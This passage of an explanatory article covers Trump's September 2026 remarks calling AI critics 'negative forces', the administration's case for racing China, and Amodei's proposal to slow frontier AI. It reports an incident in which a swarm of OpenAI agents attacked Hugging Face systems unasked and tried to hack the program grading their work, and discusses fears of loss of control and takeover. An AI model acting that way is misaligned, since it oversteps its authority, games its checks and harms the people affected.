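# Trump's dismissal of AI critics as "negative forces", September 2026

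## What Trump said in Doonbeg

On Sunday 13 September 2026, a reporter at Donald Trump's golf course in Doonbeg, Ireland, asked the US president whether the artificial intelligence (AI) industry should slow down or face more regulation. Trump replied that "negative forces" were bringing up fears about AI and that the things they warned of "won't happen". The day before, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had called for slower development, and Sam Altman, who runs its competitor OpenAI, had agreed. Trump was therefore dismissing warnings from the heads of two of the companies that build the most advanced AI, whether or not he had them in mind.

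His answer was only a few sentences long, but it touched on most of what people have argued about since: whether the harms are real, whether an American slowdown would help China, and, less directly, whether the companies' voluntary promises are enough of a safeguard.

### The vocabulary of the warnings

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time and, by extension, the companies that build them, such as Anthropic and OpenAI. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking many actions itself, such as running programs or using websites, whereas a simple chatbot only writes a reply. A company can run many agents at once, and a large number working together on one task is called a swarm.

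Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers and users did not intend. It doesn't require malice, or even anything like a wish. An agent that breaks into someone else's computer to finish its assigned job is misaligned because nobody wanted it to use those means. In the 2026 OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, a swarm of OpenAI agents similarly attacked computer systems that nobody had asked it to attack.

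The remaining two terms concern where the technology is heading. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building the next, stronger AI systems. The worry here is largely about speed, since each generation could shorten the work on the one after it and leave people less time to test what they have made. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in most fields. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who quit the industry that week, put both ideas into one accusation against OpenAI and Anthropic, which AFP's *Trump dismisses AI safety warnings as ‘negative’ forces* (2026) quoted: the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". (Since 29 September 2026 the US government has also used "Super Intelligence" as its preferred name for AI in general, so the word needs some care in official documents after that date.)

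Broadly, the fear is that frontier companies will hand more and more of their research to AI, that the resulting systems will become too capable for people to check, and that if those systems are misaligned, their agents will do damage nobody can stop. People who hold this fear disagree a good deal about how likely this outcome is and how soon it could come.

### The week of 9 to 13 September

The trip to Ireland was not a response to any of this. Reuters' *US President Trump may visit Ireland in September, ambassador says* (2026) reported in February that the Irish Open golf tournament would run from 10 to 13 September, for the first time at the Doonbeg resort, which Trump bought in 2014. By late August, a White House official had given the dates of his visit. *Trump ripped Obama for flying long distances to play golf* (Weissert, 2026) described the trip as the latest example of Trump blurring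 official business with travel that can benefit his family's company, which his sons now run day to day.

The AI news and the golf tournament happened to fall in the same week. On Wednesday 9 September, Trump's Republican party was due to open a two-day convention in Dallas, an unusual event meant to rally support before the November congressional elections. Coxon's resignation became news around the same day. Reuters' *Trump says ‘very negative forces’ raising exaggerated concerns over AI* (2026) reported that two Anthropic researchers had warned that week that AI could soon lead to human extinction. The tournament began on Thursday the 10th. On Saturday the 12th, while Trump was in Dublin, Amodei published his essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Altman and Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, quickly backed it. Trump spoke the next day, the last day of the tournament.

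### The question and the answer

Reuters has the fullest record of the exchange. Asked about a slowdown or more regulation, Trump began with China, saying that the United States was ahead in AI and that no other country was as sophisticated. He wanted that to continue "because whoever wins AI wins". On rules, he said, "We could put guardrails. We can do this and that." He then made the remarks that drew headlines, saying that "a lot of very negative forces" were raising the subject and "shouldn't be bringing it up", and that they were talking about "things that won't happen".

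In the Associated Press story *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, Superville and Tang (2026) report the same question and say Trump answered it just after watching a golfer tee off. They also quote a line that Reuters lacks, "But whoever wins with AI wins," which comes after the "negative forces" remark in their story. If both agencies have the order right, Trump began and ended with the same thought and talked about guardrails and critics in between.

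Trump made two independent arguments in his answer. He argued that the feared events will not occur, and that leading in AI brings such large gains that the United States must not fall behind. Someone could believe the dangers are real but think losing to China would be worse, or think the dangers are overblown and not care much who wins. Because Trump combined the arguments, it is hard to tell how much weight he put on each. If the warnings were simply false, he would hardly need the race with China as a reason to ignore them.

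### Where the reports disagree

The best-known discrepancy is whether Trump said "very". Reuters has "very negative forces", while the Associated Press has "negative forces". AFP's *Trump Slams Artificial Intelligence Critics As 'Negative Forces'* (2026) also omits "very" and prints the sentence unbroken. The AFP story that quoted Coxon ends the quotation after "negative" and supplies "forces" in its own words. *Trump ut mot KI-kritikere* ("Trump attacks AI critics"), from the Norwegian agency NTB, has "svært negative krefter" ("very negative forces"), but its quotations follow the Reuters text almost line by line, so it is probably a translation rather than independent evidence. Without NTB, two agencies omit "very" and one includes it. Only a recording would settle the matter, though the difference matters very little. "Negative forces" is the safer form, since every version contains it.

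Reuters and the Associated Press both report that Trump was answering a reporter's question about slowing AI down and regulating it. AFP opened with Trump hitting out at critics of AI, which could leave the impression that he had brought up the subject himself.

Trump never explicitly rejected a slowdown, but he said he wanted to keep the American lead and that "whoever wins AI wins", which seems close enough to a no to report as one. His position on regulation is less clear, and news agencies interpreted it in opposite ways. According to NTB, he rejected the idea that the industry needs stronger regulation. According to Superville and Tang, he acknowledged the need for some. Neither reading quite fits the words they quote. "We could put guardrails" means that the government is able to impose safeguards, not that it should, and the "but" that follows suggests reservations. The closest description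 is probably "not against some guardrails", from the headline of *Trump warns against slowing down AI* (Duster, 2026), an article for the American public radio network NPR.

Another unsupported paraphrase appeared in Reuters's headline and in the summary of NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). Both said Trump called the warnings exaggerated, but none of the quotations contains that word. Trump said that what the warnings described would not happen, which is a considerably stronger claim, and harder to defend, than saying that a real danger has been overstated.

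### What he left unsaid

Trump didn't name any critics or say which predictions he had in mind. He also didn't say what he meant by guardrails, which in this debate can be laws, tests that a model must pass before release, or technical blocks inside the model. He didn't explain what it would mean to "win" AI, or how anyone would know it had happened. Superville and Tang report that he thinks winning would help deal with the technology's risks, but they don't quote him explaining how.

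The most likely candidates for the "things that won't happen" are the warnings of the previous few days. Coxon had written that people who build AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". IrishCentral's *Donald Trump dismisses rising AI threats as "things that won’t happen"* (2026) summarises Amodei's worry that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of leading a swarm that takes over the whole internet. If Trump meant these warnings, it is too early to tell whether he was right, because the earliest of those dates falls in March 2027. Amodei and Coxon were also describing what could happen if the industry carried on as it was, while Trump said flatly what will happen. If nothing of the kind happens in 2027, that would be consistent with both his prediction and their warnings, since companies might have slowed down or been lucky.

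Trump may have had other critics in mind. AI had become a major issue in the election campaign, and much of the public anger had nothing to do with superintelligence. Superville and Tang describe Americans of both parties objecting to AI data centres because of lost farmland, water use and rising electricity bills. The week before, former president Barack Obama had urged the Democrats to campaign on AI, and had mentioned safety, children and lost jobs. Trump might well have meant such opponents when he spoke of people who "shouldn't be bringing it up". But in the same sentence he said that it won't happen, which would be an odd thing to say about electricity bills and water use, since those complaints are about the present. On balance, the fear of losing control of AI fits his words best, though "negative forces" may have included more people than those who hold it.

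### The same day in Washington

Other Republicans who spoke that Sunday were less dismissive. Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House's National Economic Council, said on television that he expected the administration's cyber, science and technology policy officials to meet that week to discuss next steps, and that Trump might also meet members of Congress, some of whom were alarmed themselves. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, wanted to bring industry leaders together for one big meeting. Johnson shared Trump's worry about losing ground to China and told people not to panic, but he also wanted "some guardrails, some safety measures" so that AI "doesn't run away", which is hard to square with the view that the dangers are imaginary.

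Hakeem Jeffries, who leads the Democrats in the House, believed what the company chiefs said and called for decisive action to slow AI development. He also criticised Republican leaders for sending members home for the last part of September. Superville and Tang point out that neither Johnson nor Jeffries said what Congress should do, and that even narrow attempts to regulate the technology industry have failed over the years.

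Trump had said that the critics should not be raising the subject at all. David Sacks, an investor who co-chairs a White House advisory council on science and technology, instead told the company chiefs that they could avoid superintelligence without anyone's help. The easiest way, he wrote, was "for you to agree not to build it". He did not address whether the dangers were real.

In Doonbeg, Trump had allowed that the government could put up guardrails for AI besides himself, but The Irish Times' *Donald Trump says attempts to limit artificial intelligence are part of ‘sick conspiracy’* (2026), published on Monday 14 September, reports him presenting himself as the only one it needs. He also now named a company, saying that his administration had already stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things, but he still had not said which of its chief executive's predictions he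 thought false. On 29 September, he signed the White House accord, a voluntary safety agreement with six technology companies.

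## The case for pressing ahead

Trump's remarks in Doonbeg were a blunt version of a position that his administration had held since early 2025, and that other officials have explained with more care. Reduced to its premises, it runs roughly like this:

1. Leadership in AI decides which country will have the strongest economy and armed forces.
2. The United States leads now, but it could lose that lead.
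3. The predicted disasters are speculative, or safeguards can deal with them.
4. Delay gives up large benefits.

If all four claims are true, slowing down looks like a mistake. Hardly anyone in the administration has defended them all at once, so the case has to be pieced together from several people's statements.

### From Paris to New Delhi

At an international summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance tried to move the conversation about AI "from safety to opportunity", as Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, put it a year later (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). Shivaram (2026) writes more bluntly, in *How Trump may be changing his stance on AI regulation*, that Vance scolded European countries on the trip and that safety "wasn't part of the equation" when Trump returned to office.

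The AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. Kratsios calls it a strategy for winning the AI race, based on innovation, infrastructure and international partnerships. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the White House wanted quicker permits for data centres, chip factories and their energy supply, and government finance to spread American AI abroad. A critic in the same report accused the administration of "casting away" the things that would assure Americans that AI is safe. Later that year, as states advanced their own AI rules, Trump wanted one federal standard in place of "a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes". International Business Times UK's *Donald Trump Claims Overregulation Will Allow China To Beat US* quotes him warning that China could otherwise "easily" catch up.

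In New Delhi in February 2026, Kratsios made the most complete case for pressing ahead. He argued that a focus on "safety and speculative risks" inhibits competition, entrenches incumbent companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He also thought that centralised control in the name of safety would make it more likely that someone uses AI for tyranny. He cited nuclear power as an example of the damage fear can do, describing it as a foundation for abundance that the world left unused for decades.

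The nuclear comparison is probably the best argument in the speech. A cautious government can do a great deal of harm without being blamed, because people notice an accident but not the wealth that a cancelled power station would have produced. Still, the comparison is a much stronger argument against a long halt than against a short delay. Amodei's "pacing the frontier" means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without halting training. That would postpone benefits but cancel few of them, unless the slowdown became permanent, as Kratsios thinks happened with nuclear power.

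Kratsios supported some regulation. He named lack of trust as one of two main limits on American use of AI, and said that earning trust requires frameworks that protect the public interest. He wanted rules for particular sectors and uses, and a national policy that protects children, workers and intellectual property. On this view, such regulation helps a country win because people won't use what they don't trust. But these rules apply mainly once a model is in use. They would do little about a model that gets out of its developer's control during testing, which is closer to what Amodei and Coxon were worried about.

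Congressional Republicans said similar things. Elkind (2026) reported for Fox News that in March 2026 Mike Johnson told a forum of lawmakers and technology executives that America would win "if government resists the siren song of control" and industry acts as a patriotic partner. His approach to legislation, he said in the same speech, was to "regulate only where we must".

By May, Trump and others around him had begun to talk differently about AI. Shivaram (2026), in *Trump cancels AI executive order signing*, noticed the shift while Trump was in Beijing, and reports that a week later he abruptly called off the signing of an executive order on AI, even as concern about the cybersecurity risks of some models was rising. He signed an order in June, and that month his government also forced Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models for a time. So when Trump dismissed the warnings in September,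 his administration had already acted as though some AI risks were real.

### The prize and the lead

Trump has never given much of an argument for the slogan "Whoever wins AI wins". The supporting material is mostly about size. Kratsios told his audience that the four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, and that more than three quarters of the billion people on the leading American platforms live outside the United States. Trump has said that AI will be bigger than the Industrial Revolution or the internet. He compared data centres to oil in a phone call reported in *Trump says AI concerns a "hoax"* (Kobie, 2026).

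These comparisons show that AI could be enormously valuable, but not that the leading country takes everything. Britain led the Industrial Revolution and other countries caught up, and oil made many countries rich. The slogan is literally true only if an early lead in AI would grow by itself until nobody else could close it. Recursive self-improvement is the obvious way that could happen, but it is also one of Amodei's main reasons for slowing down, so the stronger the claim that the winner takes all, the more it relies on the picture of AI that Trump calls a hoax.

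The military half of the premise is easier to defend, and some of the support comes from Beijing. RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster': Trump rejects AI danger warnings* (2026), an AFP story, reports that on the day Trump spoke in Doonbeg, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called AI "the main battleground for global technological competition" and singled out models from Anthropic and OpenAI for their hacking abilities. If Chen sees American models as a threat to China's national security, it is reasonable for American officials to care which country has the better ones.

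Speaker Mike Johnson said in a March speech that the window for American leadership "will not stay open indefinitely", according to his office's press release *Speaker Johnson*. Trump tends to sound less worried. In August he claimed in an interview that the country was "leading China in AI by a lot", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says the US leads the AI race with China*, and he repeated the phrase at the United Nations in September. That claim is in tension with the argument for haste, since a country that is far ahead has room for some delay. His defenders can fairly reply that the lead exists because nobody slowed down, and that a rival may close it faster than expected. The size of the gap therefore matters a lot, and a later section covers how it is measured.

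### "Backwards and poor"

Trump made the argument about benefits most sharply on 31 August, two weeks before Doonbeg, in a post about data centres, the large computing sites that train and run AI models. He wrote that communities would refuse one only if they wanted to end up "backwards and poor", and that places that wanted to be "successful and rich" should accept them and enjoy lower taxes and plentiful jobs. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump mocks data center opponents as wanting to stay ‘backwards and poor’* (2026) also quotes his warning against killing "the Golden Goose" and his claim that China "could not be happier" with the protests.

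The post links the benefits of AI to the race with China. More computing power means more capable AI, so in Trump's account a town that turns down a data centre makes itself poorer and helps China. The argument has some merit, because if every town refused, American companies would have to build elsewhere or build less, though a single refusal hardly matters.

"The only reason" is plainly wrong, however, because residents had others. Trump's own government had responded to one of them, the fear of higher electricity bills. In late July it updated its "Ratepayer Protection Pledge", under which AI companies are to "build, bring, or buy" their own power so that household bills don't rise. The post also leaves out who gets the money. A data centre can make a country richer while the people living beside it gain little, and Trump did nothing to back up the promise that each place would get lower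 taxes and more jobs.

Trump's willingness to press ahead despite the electoral risk suggests that he believes the economic case. Most Americans opposed more data centres in their communities, and the Republican committee that runs Senate campaigns had warned in a memo that the issue was "the anchor" around its Ohio candidate's neck.

### Sacks's reply

David Sacks answered Amodei and Altman more directly than Trump did. Reports differ on his title. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, says he was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March 2026 and then chaired the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026) ("White House technology adviser attacks American AI giants"), a Chinese account of his interview with Bloomberg on 14 September, calls him the council's co-chair. Either way, he was an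 adviser in September and no longer ran AI policy, and Trump was looking for a new czar. Sacks's reply is therefore good evidence of how people close to Trump thought, but it wasn't a government decision.

In his post of 13 September, Sacks argued that the two companies are the frontier of AI development and can slow down whenever they like. He said they should stop pretending that the government must suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and stop asking for an approval process that would replace product liability, manufacturers' legal duty to pay for harm their products cause. Amodei's essay names METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, as a suitable outside checker, but Sacks questioned its independence, calling it "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff".

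In the Bloomberg interview he added that companies have a basic obligation to make their products safe, and shouldn't offer to do so in exchange for exemptions from antitrust law or liability. He was open to narrow rules on transparency and auditing, provided the auditors were independent. He and Amodei therefore disagreed less than the tone suggests. Both wanted some kind of outside audit, but they differed over who should do it and what the companies should get in return.

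Sacks suspected regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a column by the conservative commentator Erick Erickson, gives some reasoning for this suspicion. An audit costs about the same whatever a company's size, so a large company can afford one when a start-up may not be able to, whereas liability grows with the harm a product does. By Erickson's own account, Anthropic's model Claude wrote nearly all of the column, which is a reason to check its facts but not to ignore its reasoning. Some critics of the White House share part of the suspicion. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

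Trump offered a different explanation the next day, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". On this account, the companies are foolish to want rules that would ruin them, whereas on Sacks's they are clever, because the rules would shield them from competition. It is hard to see how both could be right about the same proposals, and neither bears on whether AI is dangerous.

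The larger gap in Sacks's reply is that he answered a demand for regulation, while much of the companies' difficulty is competition. If Anthropic and OpenAI would each prefer a slower race but expect to lose customers and staff by slowing down alone, both may keep racing. Permission to slow down doesn't help with that. In a July statement, senior employees of several leading AI companies described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

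The natural solution is an agreement, and Sacks himself told the companies to agree not to build superintelligence. But an agreement between competitors to hold back a product is the kind that antitrust law exists to prevent. On 18 September, five days after his post, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, claiming that they had illegally agreed to slow AI down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's that coordination would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. According to Vanderpool (2026), the plaintiffs also cite the July statement and argue that a slowdown would give subscribers less for their money. The complaint may fail, but it shows that the companies weren't simply inventing the legal risk.

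Sacks's remarks that week suggest two answers. The first is that OpenAI and Anthropic form a duopoly, and two companies can watch each other more easily than twenty can. This argument is weakened by the fact that Google and SpaceXAI are also in the race. The better answer is liability. If each company expects to pay for the damage its models do, rushing becomes more expensive whatever its rivals decide, even without an agreement. Sacks said he agreed on this with Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who had warned that companies releasing unsafe models could face civil or even criminal cases. The European Union is moving in the same direction. Constantin notes that from 9 December 2026 it will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so injured people won't have to prove carelessness.

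Liability seems well suited to ordinary harms, where there is a victim, a court and a company able to pay, but it is much weaker for the disasters at issue in September. Amodei feared damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars or more, which could easily bankrupt the company responsible. Beyond that point, the threat of larger damages adds no deterrence, and after human extinction no lawsuit would be possible.

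Others argued that AI companies were already free to slow down, so whether they did would show if they were sincere. TechRadar's opinion piece *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* pointed out on 16 September that none of the executives had named a model that would arrive later because of the new caution. Sacks could take that as proof that the executives didn't mean what they said. But one would expect the same if no company dared to slow down first, so it does little to settle the argument between them.

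### From "hoax" to "we have to be careful"

Trump's own position hardened almost immediately. In a series of six posts on Monday 14 September, he called himself "the Hoax Buster" and said the hoax was the claim that AI would destroy the world and robots would march into American cities. The same day he phoned Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles. Huang put him on speaker, and Trump told the audience, "The whole thing is a hoax."

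Huang had been making a milder version of the case for months. In July he warned policymakers against "science fiction" fears, arguing that overreaction could slow the adoption of AI and weaken America's competitive edge, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026). Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies run on, so Huang has a financial interest in avoiding a slowdown, though that doesn't make him wrong. Sacks also leaned towards the milder version, saying that the reaction was "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026). Judging by his remarks on safety, he seems, roughly, to think that people are panicking but that there is still something to worry about, which the word "hoax" denies.

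A week later, Trump gave a reason in a 21 September post, which Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that the people now warning about AI were the same people who had said global warming would kill everyone in twelve years. This argument is poor because Amodei, Altman and Musk run AI companies, and Trump showed no link between them and that prediction. He also wrote that the planet was cooling, which is false. A better argument is that many predicted catastrophes never arrived, so people should start out sceptical of the next one. That seems right as a starting point, but it doesn't establish how much they should change their minds once there is direct evidence, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face that July.

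In the same post, Trump made a new pledge, writing "We will be careful" and adding that the Department of Justice and other law enforcement bodies would "rein things in if we have to". He made a similar argument at the United Nations the next day. *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* (Walker, 2026) quotes him rejecting any "globalist scheme" to control AI and promising to "encourage it, not rein it in", but also saying that "we have to be careful". In the longer extract in Slashdot's *Trump Denounces Attempts to Control AI* (2026), he concedes that every major new technology "brings challenges" and that AI is no exception. He said that the government had already used the Justice Department on "this very subject", but did not name a case.

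*Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that the White House accord and the order renaming AI both came on 29 September. Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), citing the trade paper *Deadline*, says Trump praised the companies' promises as "morally binding". Over about two weeks, he had become more scornful of the warnings but also more willing to talk about safeguards. He had earlier offered himself as the only guardrail, but by the end of the month he was also relying on prosecutors and a signed agreement.

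This may not be a contradiction, since Trump might think that robots taking over is nonsense while AI-assisted hacking is a real crime for the police to deal with. But he never made that distinction himself, and Amodei was worried about a swarm of agents taking over the internet, which would be both a hacking problem and a loss of control.

### What the argument needs

Whether to press ahead can be put as a comparison. Let *q* be the amount by which a slowdown raises the chance that the United States loses its lead, and *L* the cost of losing it. Let *B* be the value of benefits that arrive late or never. On the other side, let *p* be the amount by which the slowdown lowers the chance of a disaster, and *C* the cost of that disaster. Pressing ahead is then the better choice if

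*q* × *L* + *B* > *p* × *C*

Nobody knows these numbers, but the formula shows which of them each claim affects. "Whoever wins AI wins" is about *L*. Even if it is true and *L* is huge, that is no evidence that *p* or *C* is small. If the American lead is as large as Trump says, *q* is smaller for a short delay. The data centre post is mostly about *B*. Only the claim that the disasters are a hoax bears on the right-hand side, and the argument depends heavily on it, because if *C* includes the end of humanity, even a small *p* could outweigh the rest.

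*L* and *C* are also connected, because winning is worth something only if the winner controls what it has built. If an American company finished first with a system that nobody could control, the United States would not gain the benefits of winning, and China might well suffer too. This is the main weakness in treating AI as a race like the one to the Moon.

Defenders can reply that the burden of proof lies with those who predict disaster, as Kratsios's word "speculative" suggests, because a government that acted on every conceivable catastrophe would never permit anything new. That is a reasonable rule for dangers with no evidence behind them, though whether AI still belongs in that category depends on the evidence. His point about tyranny adds a risk that the formula leaves out, since powers a government takes to slow AI could outlast the danger. That risk is a strong argument against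 a global licensing authority but a weaker one against an audit.

Trump's complaint that only China is happy about the campaign against AI suggests another reply. If China carries on regardless, an American slowdown may barely lower the chance of disaster and only change who causes it. That would make *p* close to zero even if nobody had shown that the technology is safe, so the argument depends heavily on what China would do.

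Trump has only hinted at the reply that connects the whole case, which is that winning would itself help deal with AI's risks. On this view, the leader has the best models for defence and the most say over how others use AI, so *L* already includes a loss of safety. This is plausible, and safety-minded people at the AI companies have long said much the same about their own work. But a lead makes anyone safer only if the leader uses some of it to work on safety, which is close to what Amodei had asked for.

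## The company chiefs' case for slowing down

When campaigners called for a pause in AI development in 2023, Dario Amodei thought the idea made little sense. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) explains why he changed his mind. He still wanted to build AI, and he opens the essay with the diseases he expects it to cure, mentioning that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But he wrote that over the previous few months he had become convinced that safety work needed time to catch up, and that he now thought researchers could make good use of that time.

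### From testing to pacing

Amodei had already published two essays about AI's dangers that year. *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January, is about what he calls "powerful AI", roughly a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can do whatever a person can do through a computer. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026) recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings. But one warning had become central by September. In a passage quoted on Lockwood's website, Amodei wrote that AI might be only one or two years from building its own successor without human help.

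In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions facing AI to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. Amodei proposed a law modelled on aviation safety. According to The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026), outside testers would examine every model above a certain level of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that did badly. Amodei wanted the law to limit this power to those four dangers and to guard against political favouritism.

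A law like that sets a standard for each model but doesn't limit how quickly new models follow. It also acts mainly at the point of release, which may be too late if a company's unreleased models are already building the next ones. By September Amodei wanted to limit the speed as well.

"Pacing the Frontier", a July petition from senior staff of several AI companies, described the pressure not to slow down alone. Amodei's essay links to its website. The petition counts somewhat against the theory that the chiefs invented the slowdown as a business strategy, since some of their own staff had asked for it about two months earlier.

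### What changed his mind

One of Amodei's two reasons for slowing down was recursive self-improvement. He wrote that it was the main cause of AI's "drastically faster" progress since roughly that summer, and that it was starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic. He thought companies should pursue it "very carefully, if at all".

Suppose a safety team needs six months to understand a new model. The team can keep up if a new model arrives every year, but if one arrives every four months, it will still be studying the first when the second appears, and it will fall further behind with each release. Hiring more people might help. Using AI for the safety work might also help, but then the team would have to trust the systems it is supposed to be checking.

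His other reason was the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. He conceded that it hurt nobody and did very little economic damage, but the agents' behaviour alarmed him. They had even tried to hack into the program that graded their work. He argued that an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could have caused a catastrophe, which is why he warned about a takeover of the internet. Milder cases had occurred elsewhere, including at Anthropic, and he wanted every frontier company to act as if this incident had happened to it.

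The two reasons depend on each other. Fast progress would be less frightening if models reliably did what their developers intended, and a misbehaving swarm would be less frightening if its successors were not about to become much more capable. The weakest part of the argument is probably the assumption that those successors will have "a similar level of misalignment". If companies learn to train this behaviour out of their models as quickly as the models improve, the dangerous combination won't arise. Amodei thought they were unlikely to learn this in time at the current pace, but nobody can measure either rate of progress very well.

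### An extra year or two

Amodei had objected to the 2023 proposals on the grounds that nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. Models at the time could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception or hacking. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI, he said, would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models do show these behaviours, so researchers can study them directly. He called the models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what goes wrong when people don't.

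He believed that if companies spent even one or two extra years on alignment before models reach "critical levels of capability", they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. The extra time would also let the public deliberate about how to use the technology.

The argument about alignment research seems right, because it is hard to fix a fault that no existing system has. But the argument about public deliberation would have applied just as well in 2023. Legislatures are slow, as Amodei complained in June, and they didn't need a misbehaving swarm to start writing a testing law. If a pause in 2023 had produced such a law, companies would have had outside checks in place before the summer of 2026. So his account of why slowing down used to be useless is more convincing for research than for public deliberation.

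He also didn't define "critical levels of capability", so it's hard to say when the extra year would start or end. And the year helps only if companies spend it on safety. A company that delayed a release but used the time to prepare an even stronger model wouldn't make anyone safer. Much of his plan is meant to address this problem.

### The three steps

Amodei wanted each frontier company to give outside safety assessors, called embedded evaluators, continuing access close to an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how well its models are aligned. They would examine the training process as well as the finished model, so they might notice a problem months before a release test could. Amodei took the idea from banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Murphy (2026) reports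 in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* that Amodei also wanted AI companies to work with government to make the arrangement permanent.

This is the only one of the three steps that Anthropic committed to alone. The commitment doesn't slow anything down by itself, because a company can let in inspectors and keep training at full speed. Amodei valued it for verification. If companies later promise to limit their progress, checking whether they are keeping that promise will require more than reading their press releases.

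In the second step, frontier companies in democratic countries would coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". The actual slowing would happen in this step, which is also the vaguest part of the plan. "Unchecked" could mean progress that no outsider has examined, in which case a company with enough evaluators might hardly have to slow down. Or it could mean progress that AI systems make without human supervision, which would be a much tighter limit. Amodei says some of this coordination would need the antitrust exemption that Sacks objected to. Hanley and Rao also dismiss the request for an exemption, but they offer their own way to structure safety talks between the companies.

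In the third step, the United States and other democracies would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, to the extent that one is possible and can be verified. China is both the obvious partner and the obvious difficulty. Amodei thought the United States could keep its lead in a coordinated slowdown, but that claim needs separate examination.

He didn't insist on taking the steps strictly in order, and he expected some to be much harder than others. That is realistic, but it means the plan could stall after the easiest step, which would make the companies easier to inspect without slowing them down.

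Soon after the essay appeared, Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, called for a national law that would require tests of frontier models and let the government block unsafe ones. She also wanted to stop sales of the most advanced chips to China. Berkowitz (2026) quotes her statement in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. Heck largely repeated the June proposal, so Anthropic wanted pacing in addition to regulation.

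### Who endorsed what

Altman's endorsement was the most substantive. He wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and said that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators access. In effect, he accepted the goal and the first step, but he did not say how much slower OpenAI would go.

Musk wrote, "Dario is right," but didn't say which of the three steps he accepted or promise that his company would take any of them. Berkowitz points out that Anthropic is a major customer for Musk's data-centre capacity, so Musk had business reasons to stay on good terms with Amodei, although a slowdown might reduce how much Anthropic needs to rent. Murphy counted Amodei, Altman and Musk as three chief executives publicly calling for a global slowdown, which overstates what Musk wrote.

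Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was not one of the three. Berkowitz's story that Saturday included no statement from him, so the companies agreed less fully that day than some headlines suggested.

Altman had been moving in this direction before the essay came out. *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026) reports that, in an interview on Friday 11 September, he alluded to a pact with other companies to slow down while safety work caught up. He also told Shontell that he would have no problem standing up to his investors if he needed to pause or stop AI development.

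Shontell puts Amodei's estimate of the probability of doom at 10% to 25% and Musk's at 10% to 20%. Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman Won't Do IPO This Year, Calls AI Extinction Risk 'Unacceptable'* (2026) reports that Altman called even a 10% risk of human extinction by the end of the decade unacceptable. But when asked whether the risk was 10%, he said he did not know how anyone could make such an estimate. That is an honest enough answer, since nobody has a reliable method for calculating the number, but it leaves no way to tell when his promise to stop would apply.

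Altman said it would be an "ill-advised moment to go public", given everything happening with safety, and that OpenAI would not list its shares on the stock market until 2027. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports his explanation that safety, not business pressure, must decide how fast the company moves. A listed company that delays a product can expect its share price to fall and its shareholders to complain, so staying private makes it easier for OpenAI to slow down, though it doesn't oblige the company to do so.

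Anthropic, by contrast, was pursuing a listing at a valuation of $2 trillion, Randall (2026) reported on 14 September in *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization*. Anthropic was about to take on new shareholders even though its chief had made the fuller case for slowing down.

### A limit on how smart AI gets

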